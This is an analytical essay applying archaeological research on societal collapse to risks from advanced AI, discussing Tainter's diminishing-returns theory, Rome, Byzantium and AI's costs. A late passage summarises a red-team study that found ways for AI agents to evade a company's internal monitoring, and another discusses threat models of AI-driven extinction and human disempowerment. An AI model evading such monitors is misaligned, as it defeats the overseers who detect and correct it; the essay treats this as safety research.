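# What research on the collapse of past societies can teach about AI-driven catastrophe

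## What counts as a collapse, and what would count as one driven by AI?

Societal collapse is the rapid breakdown of a complex society into simpler or smaller ones. The best-known cases are the western Roman Empire, the Classic Maya cities of Mexico and Central America, and the palace states of Bronze Age Greece. Archaeologists have identified many others, including Egypt's Old Kingdom and the towns of Chaco Canyon in New Mexico. Scholars study these cases to learn why large, organised societies break down, and the wider public has long read them as warnings, at different times about moral decay, deforestation or climate. More recently, some researchers have argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to the collapse of modern civilisation, to human extinction, or to a future in which people survive but have lost any real say in what happens to them.

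Whether past collapses can teach anything about AI-driven catastrophe depends first on what "collapse" means, and the word is used loosely. In *Introducing Collapse*, the archaeologist Middleton (2017) describes a BBC radio report that a moderate drought about 1,100 years ago had been enough to cause the Maya collapse. Middleton looked up the research, in which two oceanographers described a complex process that took two centuries, and also a catastrophic depopulation. The broadcast did not make clear whether the drought had ended a people, a set of kings, a group of cities or a culture. These are different events, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

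### Tainter's definition and Diamond's

Most later writers cite the definition of collapse in Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). Tainter defines collapse as a political process in which a society rapidly loses a significant part of "an established level of sociopolitical complexity". The loss must happen within a few decades, and the society must have been at that level, or developing towards it, for more than one or two generations. The second condition excludes the break-up of the Carolingian Empire in early medieval Europe, which he regards as a failed attempt at building an empire. He calls milder or slower losses weakness or decline.

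Complexity here means the number of different roles, institutions and levels of control in a society, and how they fit together. Tainter cites counts of no more than a few dozen distinct social roles in a hunter-gatherer society and 10,000 to 20,000 occupations in modern European censuses, and an industrial society may contain more than a million kinds of social role in all. The scale is continuous, so simple societies can collapse too. Settled farmers who leave their villages and go back to foraging have collapsed, in Tainter's sense, just as Rome did. The usual signs of collapse are less specialised work, weaker central control, less trade, less building of monuments, a poorer flow of information and a smaller territory under one government. The society often breaks up into smaller units it had absorbed, such as villages or formerly independent kingdoms. Tainter's theory is that collapse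 happens because extra complexity eventually stops being worth the resources it takes, but one can accept the definition and reject the theory.

The geographer Jared Diamond reached a much larger audience with a different definition. Diamond (2011), in *Collapse*, a revised edition of a 2005 book, defines collapse as a drastic fall in the number of people "and/or political/economic/social complexity" that affects a large area and lasts a long time. He wanted a definition that was neither too strict nor too broad. In a passage that RealKM's *Collapse* reproduces, he explains that requiring everybody to die would exclude most of the cases that people recognise, while hardly anyone would call the American downturn of 2008 or Ireland's population loss in the famine of 1846–1851 a collapse. Ireland is an odd example, since its population kept falling for decades afterwards.

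Middleton calls Diamond's focus on population almost the opposite of Tainter's view. That is fair to how Diamond tells his stories, but it goes too far as a reading of his definition, because "and/or" means that a loss of complexity qualifies by itself. Unlike Tainter, Diamond also includes cases in which people die or leave in great numbers, whatever happens to their institutions. He requires the loss to last for an extended time, while Tainter requires it to be rapid.

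These differences affect which real cases count as collapses. Egypt's Old Kingdom broke up in 2181 BC, and by Tainter's dates a new dynasty began to restore order and unity in 2131 BC. Tainter counts this as a collapse, but it is unclear whether fifty years is an "extended time" in Diamond's sense. The Black Death, by contrast, killed perhaps half the population of Europe in the fourteenth century, which is surely drastic, yet the states of medieval Europe survived and went on developing. The dispute over Norse Greenland is about facts as well as definitions. Diamond considers it a complete collapse, in which thousands of inhabitants starved, died in fighting or emigrated until nobody remained. Middleton replies that the settlements were two precarious outposts of a parent culture that carried on elsewhere, and that recent research suggests an orderly departure. On that account, Greenland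 does not meet Tainter's definition.

Tainter's definition has a large practical advantage because it separates deaths from political breakdown, so a historian can ask whether one caused the other. A definition that joins them with "and/or" makes that question hard even to state.

### States, societies and civilisations

In *Nothing Lasts Forever*, a review of environmental explanations of collapse, Middleton (2012) concludes that "it is political entities that collapse". Peoples and civilisations usually continue. This reasoning relies on a distinction that the archaeologists George Cowgill and Norman Yoffee urged in 1988. A state is a political organisation whose government claims authority over a territory. A society is the wider body of people and the relations among them. A civilisation is the cultural tradition around the state, including its languages, literature and customs. States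 rose and fell in Mesopotamia for some three thousand years, while scribes kept writing cuneiform until perhaps the third century AD. The Maya states of the southern lowlands disappeared, along with their kings and royal monuments, but Maya people and much of Maya culture survived.

This pattern should be common for several reasons. Much of what vanishes in a collapse, such as palaces, inscriptions and fine crafts, belonged to the elite, and farmers may have had little to do with it. People also move, so a city can empty without its population dying. And new rulers often adopt the old rulers' symbols because those symbols are useful. Some archaeologists even question whether "collapse" is the right word. Sharratt (2023), reviewing research on the aftermath of collapse in the Americas, agrees that the evidence contradicts stories of apocalypse and disappearance, but objects that too much emphasis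 on continuity hides how varied and changeable these periods were.

Tainter uses "civilisation" differently, to mean the cultural system of a complex society. It can vanish only when the complexity does, though individual states may come and go within it. The disagreement matters less than it seems if writers say which unit is supposed to have collapsed, but many do not. Middleton sorts the units in the literature into single communities, political units, cultures, interconnected systems of states, and populations, and doubts that they can be compared freely. An empire breaking up, for example, is a different kind of event from an island losing its population.

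Western Rome is a good test of these distinctions. In AD 395 the Roman Empire divided for the last time into eastern and western halves. The western government then lost province after province, and in 476 the Germanic commander Odoacer deposed its last emperor. A state certainly ended, and its territory broke up into several kingdoms. Tainter treats this as a prime example of collapse, but it fits his definition only loosely, since 81 years is longer than a few decades. Roman culture continued, as the new rulers adopted parts of it, so some historians prefer to speak of a transformation of the Roman world. Middleton reports that the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins objects to this language because it gives no hint of a crisis, or of any end to that world. Ward-Perkins has a point, since a neutral word can hide what people lived through. But the two sides are partly talking about different things,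 one about the western state, which collapsed, and the other about Roman culture, which was transformed by those who inherited it.

The Soviet Union is harder to classify. It had lasted about seventy years when it dissolved into fifteen states in 1991, so its level of complexity was established and the loss was fast. Diamond mentions it as a society that declined rapidly after reaching its peak. Middleton cites it in passing as a possible change of regime within a continuing entity. Cowgill would not call the fragmentation of an empire a collapse, because the surviving parts may lose no complexity. Tainter similarly observes that Britain, France and Spain lost their empires without their governments at home collapsing. The most defensible verdict is that the Soviet state collapsed. Whether Soviet society also collapsed depends on how much organisation each successor republic lost.

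Decline is no easier to identify. Historians have found its supposed symptoms in societies that did not go on to collapse. Middleton discusses two historians of the Western Zhou dynasty in China, which ended in military defeat in 771 BC. Li Feng blames a particular strategy of the last king but also sees a long weakening behind the defeat. Edward Shaughnessy thinks that the year would have seemed little different from the years before and after it. Anyone who assumes that decline must precede collapse will tend to find signs of decline.

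### What the past leaves behind

Archaeologists have to infer a loss of complexity in a society that ended three thousand years ago from texts, the remains of settlements and proxies. A proxy is a measurable trace of something that can no longer be observed directly. Pollen in a lake bed can be a proxy for past vegetation, and tree rings or the chemistry of a stalagmite can be proxies for past rainfall.

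Each kind of evidence has weaknesses. Written records tend to run out during a collapse, when they would be most useful, because the scribes worked for the failing administration. The records of the Hittite Empire in Anatolia dwindle towards the end of the thirteenth century BC and then stop. Evidence from settlements is more plentiful. In Mycenaean Greece, according to Tainter's figures, the number of occupied sites fell from 320 in the thirteenth century BC to 130 in the twelfth and 40 in the eleventh, and estimates of the population loss range from 75 to 90 per cent. But the number of sites is an imperfect measure of population, because families may move together into fewer places or start to live in ways that leave less behind, and sites dated to the same period may not have been inhabited at the same time.

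Similar ruins can also have different causes. Middleton compares the Black Death with Detroit, whose population fell from nearly 2 million in the 1950s to about 714,000 by 2010. The abandoned buildings might look much alike to a later archaeologist, even though the Black Death killed people and Detroit's residents had mostly left to make a living elsewhere.

Accurate dates help establish both whether a society collapsed and why. If the date of a city's abandonment is uncertain by fifty years either way, we cannot tell whether the city emptied within the few decades Tainter's definition allows or declined over a century. Dates matter even more for identifying causes, because a drought cannot have caused a collapse that began before it. Middleton cites research by Lisa Maher and colleagues on the prehistoric southern Levant, where some cultural changes appear to have come before the climate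 shifts that earlier scholars had blamed for them.

### Three outcomes for AI

Writers on AI risk have developed their own vocabulary. The conceptual paper *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) distinguishes three extreme outcomes but does not estimate how likely any of them is.

Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A disaster that killed billions would fall short of it.

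Sienicki and Sienicki define civilisational collapse as a large and persistent decline in the organisational, technological, economic and institutional capacities that sustain the present global civilisation. The collapse is irreversible if humans survive but have permanently lost the conditions for restoring enough of those capacities. Recovery need not bring back today's institutions. The definition sets no numerical threshold for the decline, so anyone who applies it has to say which functions matter and how much of them must be lost.

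Permanent human disempowerment means that humanity loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it. People routinely delegate decisions without losing this influence, but they would lose it if they could never again challenge the decisions, change the objectives or replace the systems.

In all three cases, "driven by AI" is a claim about causes and needs its own support. The paper allows for several routes, including a system that pursues the wrong objective, people who use AI to do harm, careless organisations, and competition that rewards hasty deployment. None of these requires a conscious or hostile machine. Attributing the outcome to any of them takes an account of how the first failure spread, why the safeguards did not stop it and why recovery failed. A global breakdown would not qualify just because AI systems were running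 at the time.

The table sets the three outcomes against the historical definitions, with civilisation in its cultural sense in the last column.

| Outcome | Collapse for Tainter? | Collapse for Diamond? | End of a civilisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Yes, if complexity goes within a few decades | Yes | Yes, unless non-human successors count |
| Irreversible civilisational collapse | Yes, if the loss is rapid; otherwise decline | Yes | Not necessarily |
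| Permanent disempowerment | No, if complexity holds or grows | No, if population and complexity hold | Not necessarily |

Permanence separates the middle row from past collapses, even though that row looks like the natural place for history and AI risk to overlap. Between the seventh and tenth centuries AD, the irrigated heartland of Mesopotamia collapsed so severely that, on Tainter's account, the basis for urban life vanished from perhaps 10,000 square kilometres for centuries. Nomads were the main claimants to the region until modern times. The collapse lasted a very long time, but it was neither irreversible nor global. Tainter's cases include many in which a particular state never returned, but none in which humanity lost the capacity to build complex societies.

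In the bottom row, people are disempowered, but Sienicki and Sienicki stress that they might still be numerous and materially prosperous. Factories, courts and laboratories could multiply and become more specialised and closely coordinated than ever, while people stopped directing any of them. By most of Tainter's signs, such a society would be at its peak. Diamond's definition would not count this as a collapse either. His prologue lists the closest historical parallel, the replacement of one governing elite by another, among the milder kinds of decline that fall short of collapse.

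One objection to this conclusion is that Tainter's counts of social roles assume that people fill them. If only roles held by humans count, human society might become much simpler while the whole system of humans and machines became more complex, and a rapid change of that kind could qualify as a collapse of the human part. The historical definition does not settle whether an occupation still belongs to a society once no person does the work, because the question did not arise for earlier societies. But calling this change a collapse would obscure the fact that people can lose control of a society that works very well, which "disempowerment" describes better.

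The difference carries over into the arithmetic of risk. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI helps to bring about, and let E be the event that at least one of the three permanent outcomes occurs. Let Q be the probability of avoiding all three, given that C has happened. Then, in slightly simplified notation, Sienicki and Sienicki have

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

To use invented figures, if the catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would then have a 10 per cent chance of leading to a permanent outcome, the first term is 1 per cent. The second term, which includes a gradual loss of human influence without a catastrophe, could be larger or smaller and cannot be inferred from the first. Past collapses may help explain how societies fail under shock and how they recover, which bears on the first term, but they are a poor guide to the second.

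### Judging beforehand and explaining afterwards

Diagnosis can mean judging how much danger a society is in or explaining why it failed. Both use much of the same evidence but can go wrong in different ways.

Someone judging beforehand whether a society will collapse does not know how events will turn out. Around AD 270 the Roman Empire was split into three, with a breakaway state in Gaul, Spain and Britain and another power based at Palmyra in the east. An observer would have had good reason to call it finished, but the emperor Aurelian reunited it within a few years, and the western half lasted another two centuries. An observer could just as easily miss a collapse, if Shaughnessy is right that 771 BC would have looked like an ordinary year in Zhou China. A probability estimate is not wrong merely because the less likely outcome happened. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about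 extinction, which could happen even if the best prior estimate had put its chance very low.

Someone explaining a collapse afterwards knows how it ended, which makes every earlier difficulty look like a step towards the end. They have to find out which difficulties mattered. For the outcomes that AI researchers fear most, this may not be possible in the ordinary way. Extinction would leave no human to investigate. Survivors of a collapse, or people who had lost control of their institutions, could establish what they had lost and perhaps how, but the fact that they had not yet recovered would not prove that they never could. To call the loss irreversible, they would need evidence about why every realistic way to recover was closed, so their explanation would have to include a prediction.

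## Do societies collapse because complexity stops paying?

Tainter thinks that most of them do. His argument starts from the fact that people tend to respond to a problem by adding something. A kingdom short of food digs canals and appoints officials to share out the water. A kingdom with a hostile neighbour raises an army, then hires clerks to pay it. Each addition makes the society more complex, and at first it usually works. Over time, further additions use more resources and achieve less, until the society no longer has enough left to withstand a shock and collapses when one arrives.

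The theory has four premises. Human societies are organisations for solving problems. They need energy to keep going, and before fossil fuels this came mostly from food and human labour. A more complex society takes more resources per person to run. Investment in complexity often reaches a point of falling marginal returns, where each extra unit of investment brings less benefit than the one before.

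The idea that societies exist to solve problems is disputable, since a pyramid may solve a problem for the king but burden everyone else. Tainter replies that the burdens and benefits of complexity matter whether people gain from it or suffer from it, because rulers who give little in return must spend more on force or display. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whose benefits we should count.

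Tainter's argument depends mainly on the premise that returns to complexity fall. They fall, he argues, because people use the cheapest solutions first. Removing all the organic waste from a sugar factory costs a hundred times as much as removing 30 per cent of it. *Social complexity and sustainability* (Tainter, 2006) adds the case of American dairy farmers, who between 1850 and 1910 began to milk in winter, feed their cows better and keep them cleaner. The yield per cow rose by half, but output per unit of labour fell by 17.5 per cent. Tainter also calculates that the productivity of American health care dropped by nearly 60 per cent between 1930 and 1982, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. He divides life expectancy by the share of national product spent on health, which gives an average over all spending and is a poor guide to the return on the last dollar. The measure also omits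 benefits other than longer life, such as being able to walk again after a broken hip.

As returns fall, the government uses up its reserves on ordinary running costs. Bad harvests and border wars keep happening, but it now has to pay for them out of current income. Taxpayers meanwhile get less for their taxes, and some of them, rich landowners as well as peasants, decide they would do better alone. They evade taxes, stop caring who governs them or break away, and the government has to spend still more to keep control of them. Eventually the society breaks up or falls to an enemy it could once have beaten.

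In Tainter's view, foragers with room to disperse can sometimes stay at the best point on the curve, but crowded societies cannot, because new problems keep arising and require new organisation. Only what he calls an energy subsidy, such as conquered territory or coal, can raise returns again, and even that works only for a time.

### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented. Each step up in complexity, say another layer of officials, costs 10 units of resources a year.

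| Level of complexity | Total benefit | Total cost | Surplus | Marginal return on the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 45 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 65 | 30 | 35 | 20 |
| 4 | 78 | 40 | 38 | 13 |
| 5 | 84 | 50 | 34 | 6 |
| 6 | 82 | 60 | 22 | −2 |

Suppose repelling an invasion takes 30 units. The society can cover that from one year's surplus at level 4 but not at level 6. Level 6 also leaves people with slightly less than they had at level 2, so a province that could manage by itself at level 2 has a reason to leave.

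The example shows a weakness in how Tainter states his argument. He says a society becomes increasingly vulnerable once the marginal return starts to fall, which here happens at level 3. But at levels 3 and 4 each step still brings in more than the 10 units it requires, so the surplus grows and the society becomes safer. The surplus starts to shrink at level 5, where a step requires 10 units and brings in 6. Any well-run farm or firm normally operates with falling marginal returns, so they aren't enough to show danger. Evidence of danger has to show that the marginal return has dropped below the marginal cost.

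It is also unclear why anyone would take the fifth step. Presumably a new enemy has appeared, and without a larger army the total benefit would have fallen from 78 to, say, 60. In that case the fifth step was sensible, and the enemy contributed as much to the shrinking surplus as the army did. So evidence that a society was putting in more effort for less benefit does not by itself show that complexity was the cause, because its problems may have got worse or its resources may have run down.

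### Rome's army, taxes and coinage

We have better figures for Rome than for any other ancient case. Under the Republic, conquest paid for itself. In 167 BC the Romans seized the treasury of the king of Macedonia and stopped taxing themselves. The annexation of Pergamon in 130 BC doubled the state budget from 100 to 200 million sesterces, and Pompey's conquest of Syria in 63 BC raised it to 340 million. But each conquest yielded plunder only once, while garrisons had to be paid every year. Augustus, the first emperor, largely gave up expansion. When Trajan resumed it in the early second century, the booty apparently did not cover the cost of his campaigns. The emperors therefore had to fund the defense of a very long frontier from each year's harvest.

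The army was always their largest expense. According to Tainter, Augustus kept 25 legions and paid each legionary 225 denarii (the main silver coin) a year. Septimius Severus, who ruled from 193 to 211, paid 400. His dynasty enlarged the army to 33 legions, and by 235 pay had reached 750. Emperors covered the shortfall partly by putting less silver in the coins. According to Tainter's later article, the denarius was 98 per cent silver until Nero began to debase it in AD 64, and averaged 58 per cent under Severus. By the 260s the coin meant to replace it held less than 5 per cent.

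The rise in legionaries' pay over the two centuries from Augustus to Severus mostly made up for debased coinage. Augustus paid 225 denarii that were 98 per cent silver, which contained as much silver as about 220 pure ones. Severus paid 400 at 58 per cent, equivalent to about 233, and his soldiers may even have received less silver than Augustus's, since the coin had also become smaller. The growth of the army and civil service is better evidence of rising costs. After fifty years of civil war and invasion, the emperors Diocletian and Constantine doubled the size of the army around the year 300 and greatly enlarged the civil service. They also forced many sons to take up their fathers' occupations and tied tenants to the land.

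Farmers paid for most of this, supplying perhaps 90 per cent of the later Roman Empire's revenue. A writer of the time complained that taxes had doubled between 324 and 364. Landowning peasants owed about a third of their crop in tax. Under the emperor Valens (364–378), farmers in some provinces abandoned between a third and a half of the arable land.

Tainter's explanation of these empty fields is among the best-reasoned parts of his book. He argues that taxes explain them better than worn-out soil, a shortage of labour or barbarian raids, which others had blamed. Egyptians gave up land as readily as anyone, although the Nile renewed their soil each year. Some landowners abandoned estates that still had slaves and tenants, and the provinces with the most deserted land were not always the ones that barbarians had ravaged. Taxes, however, were due whether or not anybody farmed the land. Ruling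 out the other explanations supports this one only if no plausible cause has been left out. Plague killed as many as a quarter to a third of the people in some areas after 165, and returned between 250 and 270. Fewer people need less food, so farmers might have abandoned poor land even under light taxes.

To support the last step in the theory, that a shock a society could once survive becomes fatal, he compares shocks from different periods. Rome recovered from severe defeats by Hannibal in the third century BC, but losses that were smaller relative to its size and wealth crippled it at Hadrianople in AD 378. The invasions of the first decade of the fifth century were also smaller than those the emperors Claudius II and Probus had repelled some 130 years earlier. If those estimates of size are right, the empire had changed more than its enemies had. This is stronger evidence than the coinage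 because it holds the shock roughly constant, but it doesn't show whether the weakness came from costly administration, civil war or lost population.

The eastern half of the Roman Empire had much the same institutions as the western half, and it survived. Tainter points out that the East had about three times the West's budget and a northern frontier less than half as long, and that its rival Persia would have absorbed any territory it gave up. These are good explanations, but they suggest that wealth and geography decided which half fell, since both halves carried the burden of complexity.

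The Eastern Roman, or Byzantine, Empire simplified itself and later recovered, which is evidence against the view that complexity can only grow until it breaks. After losing its richest provinces to the Arabs, the government halved its soldiers' pay around 659, as it had in 616, and then gave them land to support themselves. It merged civil administration into the army. Cities shrank to fortified hilltops, and few people learned more than basic reading and arithmetic. Tainter credits this simplification with the later recovery, in which the empire nearly doubled in size after 840. By most of the signs on his own list, seventh-century Byzantium looks like a collapsed society. He classes it as a case of resilience because the state absorbed the shock and rebuilt itself, but someone writing in 700 could not have known that it would recover.

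### Attempts to test the theory

Tainter asked whether his theory made sense of three cases, Rome, the Classic Maya and Chaco Canyon, and concluded that it did. He did not claim that this was a quantitative test, and no ancient society that collapsed kept the records needed for one. Since all three societies collapsed, they cannot show whether falling returns were any less common in societies that lasted, a problem statisticians call selection on the outcome.

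The political scientist Thompson (2004) made a wider comparison in *Complexity, Diminishing Marginal Returns, and Serial Mesopotamian Fragmentation*. Between about 3800 and 1000 BC, five periods of central rule in Mesopotamia, including the empires of Akkad and Hammurabi, gave way to periods of small independent states, so researchers can compare good times and bad in the same region. Thompson examined how eleven measures related to one another from 3400 to 1000 BC, covering climate, trade, invasions, changes of regime, city populations and the extent of central control.

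Thompson could hardly imagine measuring marginal returns directly, so he used urban population as a proxy, adding up estimates for every city of more than 10,000 people. He reasoned that populations grow while a society solves its problems efficiently, and stagnate or shrink when it no longer can. On this measure, he found relatively strong support for a close link between falling returns and political fragmentation. Both were less closely linked to crises such as invasions and lost trade than he had expected.

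That result supports the theory, but not very strongly. When a centralised state breaks up, people often leave its cities, so a fall in urban population may be part of the fragmentation rather than its cause. Thompson concedes that if city populations do not follow the total population, they become another measure of fragmentation. He also linked worsening climate to both population decline and fragmentation, so drought could have caused both. Five cycles are also few for a statistical analysis with eleven variables.

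The chemist Ugo Bardi and two co-workers took a different approach and built a model. In its simplest form, the model of Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018), in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, has two stocks, natural resources (R) and the economy (E). The economy uses up resources at a rate that depends on the size of both, and wears out at a rate that depends on its own size. If a and b are constants and nothing replaces the resources, this amounts to

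dR/dt = −aRE and dE/dt = aRE − bE.

Bardi and colleagues treat production, the flow aRE, as the benefit of complexity, and the size of the economy as complexity. When they plot production against the size of the economy, the curve rises, flattens and turns down, much like the curve in Tainter's book. It then loops back, so an economy of a given size produces less during the decline than it did during growth. They got similar loops from a model with a separate stock for bureaucracy, from Roman figures for army size and state income, and from the American whaling fleet. They conclude that the results support Tainter.

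In the model's equations, however, returns fall because the mine or the fishery runs out. Production divided by the size of the economy is aR, which depends only on the resources that are left, so returns would fall in the same way even if organisation never became less efficient. In the larger version, bureaucracy raises production, though it also draws capital away from the economy. Bardi and colleagues are themselves surprised that Tainter's 1988 book never mentions the depletion of Rome's silver and gold mines in Spain. A shortage of silver would lead an emperor to debase his coins, and so would an oversized army. Different causes can leave the same traces, which is called equifinality, so we cannot infer from the shape of the curve which of them was at work.

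Tainter might answer that depletion is one kind of falling return, and his examples include mines and oil wells. But the two versions imply different remedies. If officials and soldiers cost more than they bring in, cutting their number should help, whereas in the model a smaller bureaucracy does not restore the old prosperity. Byzantium recovered after cutting its costs, which favours Tainter's version, but its main resource was farmland, which renews itself, unlike a silver mine.

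### Can any collapse count against it?

Nobody has found a common unit for complexity. Researchers can count officials, occupations or levels of government, but they have no agreed way to combine things as different as tax collectors and irrigation canals into one total. The benefits of complexity are even harder to measure, because many of them are events that didn't happen, such as invasions or revolts. A historian can nearly always argue that the people of a failing state were getting poor value from its complexity, but the clearest evidence for this tends to be the state's failure, which is what the argument is supposed to explain.

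Tainter applies his theory to some societies on little evidence. He writes that it is unknown whether the Harappan civilisation of the Indus valley was one state or many, and suggests that if there were many, competition among them could have lowered their returns on complexity. For the Hohokam of Arizona, he relies on signs of malnutrition in 36 burials. He says the attitudes of the late Maya and the people of Chaco towards their rulers "cannot be known, but can easily be imagined". He offers the minor cases as suggestions for research, which is fair. But he also counts it in the theory's favour that it can absorb nearly all its rivals, from peasant revolts to natural disasters, and this makes it hard for any particular collapse to contradict the theory.

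Societies that survive falling returns do not easily contradict Tainter's theory either, because he holds that such a society will collapse only in a power vacuum, where no neighbour is strong enough to take it over. Otherwise it weakens slowly, like the Ottoman Empire, or changes rulers. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because these survivors would otherwise be the most obvious counterexamples.

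The theory does make one claim that evidence could refute. If collapse removes burdens that no longer brought enough benefit, many ordinary people should be better off afterwards. Tainter cites North Africa, which grew more prosperous under the Vandals and declined again when Justinian reconquered it and restored imperial taxes. But archaeologists have found material decline in much of the former western Roman empire. The southern Maya lowlands also lost most of their people. Tainter admits that this is hard to reconcile with a beneficial collapse, though he doubts that the deaths and the political breakdown happened at the same time.

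His best-known claim about timing is no test at all. Once returns are falling, Tainter writes, collapse becomes a "mathematical likelihood", needing little more than the passage of time. If Germanic tribes had not brought down Rome, then Arabs, Mongols or Turks would have done so later. The mathematics is simple. If a society has the same probability p of collapsing in any year, independently of other years, the probability that it collapses within n years is

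1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With an invented risk of half a per cent a year, the chance of collapse is 63 per cent after 200 years, 92 per cent after 500 and 99 per cent after 1,000. The formula does not include complexity. A society with excellent returns on complexity and a yearly risk of a tenth of a per cent would still have a 63 per cent chance of collapsing within 1,000 years. Any constant risk above zero makes collapse nearly certain over a long enough period, whether the risk comes from bad government or volcanoes.

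Testing the theory would require checking whether the yearly risk of collapse, p, rises as marginal returns on complexity fall. If the risk were 0.2 per cent a year while returns were good and 1 per cent once they were poor, the chance of collapse over a century would be 18 per cent in the first case and 63 per cent in the second. The theory predicts a difference of this kind, and measuring it would take data on many societies, including ones that did not collapse. How long states last is relevant evidence, but risk could rise with a state's age for reasons other than falling returns. The eastern half of the Roman Empire also faced the Arabs, and it survived for some eight centuries after their first conquests.

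### Has AI made research pay again?

In industrial societies, new knowledge has done much to offset the declining returns on complexity, as conquest did for Rome, so the theory bears on AI mainly through research. Tainter expected the returns on research to decline too. He quotes the economist F. M. Scherer, who observed that if research spending must grow by 4 or 5 per cent a year to raise productivity by 2 per cent, everybody will eventually have to be a scientist.

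Later studies supported him for a time. *Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation* (Strumsky, Lobo and Tainter, 2010) found that the number of American patents per inventor fell by more than a fifth between 1974 and 2005. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020) calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a steady rate only because the industry kept hiring more researchers. Patents are a poor measure of ideas because companies also file them for legal reasons, but the chip figures don't have that weakness.

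The evidence from 2026 looks very different. The writer djbinder (December 2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as solved within six months, during a wave of results by AI systems. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. The research group Epoch AI (September 2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test, drops about 13-fold a year. The price of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell far faster than that average, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop.

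In mathematics, then, AI has reversed the decline in what research achieves. It has probably reversed the decline in returns too, but returns are measured relative to cost, and djbinder counted solutions without including the cost of the computing used to find them. Epoch's figures show that a fixed level of performance is getting cheaper, but they don't establish that the next dollar spent at the frontier achieves more than the last one did.

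It is harder to say how far this extends beyond mathematics. A proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it, but a new drug still needs years of trials in patients, and a new power station needs land, steel and permission. The list of famous problems is also finite. At 32 solved every six months, the remaining 68 would last little more than a year, though they are probably harder. Mathematicians will pose new problems, but the surge may partly reflect a stock of older ones that had come within reach all at once.

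None of this would refute Tainter, who expected such episodes. He drew a second version of his curve, in which an invention or a new source of energy makes returns rise for a while before they fall again. In 1988 he named microprocessors as a possible exception to the general trend. He accepted that better information technology reduces the resources needed for organisation, but added that this too would "ultimately" run into diminishing returns. Perhaps it will, but his theory sets no limit on how long a reprieve can last, so we can't use it to work out whether AI has delayed diminishing returns by ten years or a thousand.

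Tainter argued that a society can replace scarce wood with plastic, but that nothing can replace social and political organisation. AI may weaken this claim, because AI agents now do some of the work of clerks, analysts and managers. If they can do it reliably and at a small fraction of the cost, there would be a substitute for the most expensive part of a complex society.

### The cost of running and watching AI

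AI also adds burdens that must be weighed against these gains. In *Energy, complexity, and sustainability*, Tainter (2011) rejects the common view that societies become complex because they have energy to spare. He argues that people more often add complexity to solve a problem, then have to find the energy to sustain it. Extra energy allows further complexity, which creates new problems, so energy use and complexity push each other upwards in an energy-complexity spiral. He infers that voluntary conservation will not be enough to make a society sustainable.

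AI fits the pattern in some ways. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's consumption, and projects about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. Those figures include data centres unrelated to AI, though AI accounts for much of the expected growth. Electricity use is rising even as the price of any given task falls sharply, because people respond to cheaper AI by using much more of it. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (Girard, Rio and Couillet, 2025) applies Tainter's idea of complexity to digital technology as a whole. It describes devices that contain up to 50 chemical elements, and advanced chips that depend on a machine only one Dutch company makes. It argues that a society organised around such systems cannot easily go back. The paper advocates using less digital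 technology, but its point about dependence holds even for readers who reject that goal.

AI's energy use is modest so far. A few per cent of the world's electricity would be well worth using if AI sped up medicine and engineering as it has sped up mathematics. AI might also help to find the new source of energy that Tainter thought industrial society would need. The spiral becomes dangerous only if energy use keeps rising after the benefits have levelled off.

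The cost of oversight may be harder to reduce, because much of the work is still done by humans. Suppose, with invented prices, that an AI system does a job for 10 dollars and a person checks the result for 1 dollar. If the price of the AI work falls 13-fold a year, as in Epoch's estimate, and the price of checking stays the same, the total falls from 11 dollars to about 1.77 after one year and 1.06 after two. Over those two years, checking grows from 9 to 94 per cent of the total. The job is much cheaper than before, but almost all the remaining savings would have to come from checking less. Companies can also give the checking to other AI systems, but then someone has to check those systems.

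*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), by the evaluation group METR, describes how two researchers with deep access spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to watch its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also found that when testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its runs of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) reports that the company now monitors every such run for its most capable models. This is an example of Tainter's first premise, because OpenAI added a layer of control to deal with a newly discovered problem. The testing took little work and led to a large improvement, so AI oversight is probably still on the early part of the curve, where added complexity brings large benefits. Later gaps will probably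 take more work to find.

Tainter was wary of this kind of application. He said he had chosen his modern examples of falling returns "eclectically" and had not examined any economy thoroughly, and he thought it hard to know whether industrial society as a whole had passed the turning point. He was more definite that no nation could any longer collapse alone, because a neighbour would absorb its people and territory or a larger power would pay to keep it going. Three years later the Soviet Union broke up, and no neighbour absorbed it and no larger power kept it going. The prediction may still hold if it applies to societies rather than states, but a forecast that needs this qualification after the fact is a poor guide to the next case.

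Tainter's reasoning may be more useful for understanding AI than his forecast. He was thinking of rivals of roughly equal strength, like the Maya cities or the states of early modern Europe. Such rivals can't stop investing, however poor the return, because the others would take advantage. Each advance soon meets a countermeasure, so they all spend more and none becomes safer. Companies and governments that compete over AI are in a similar position, except that AI also produces things people want, which a larger army mostly does not. Where they compete only for advantage, as in cyberattack and defence, spending could rise for years without making anybody more secure. The competition would also use up money, skilled people and attention that they would need in an emergency.

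## Did Easter Island destroy itself?

A much better-known explanation of collapse is that a society ruins the environment that feeds it. Scholars call this the ecocide thesis. Its standard example is Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, a volcanic island of 164 square kilometres in the south-eastern Pacific. Diamond's *Collapse* made the island famous as a warning. Researchers have tested this case more thoroughly than most because the thesis includes a definite claim about how many people died and when.

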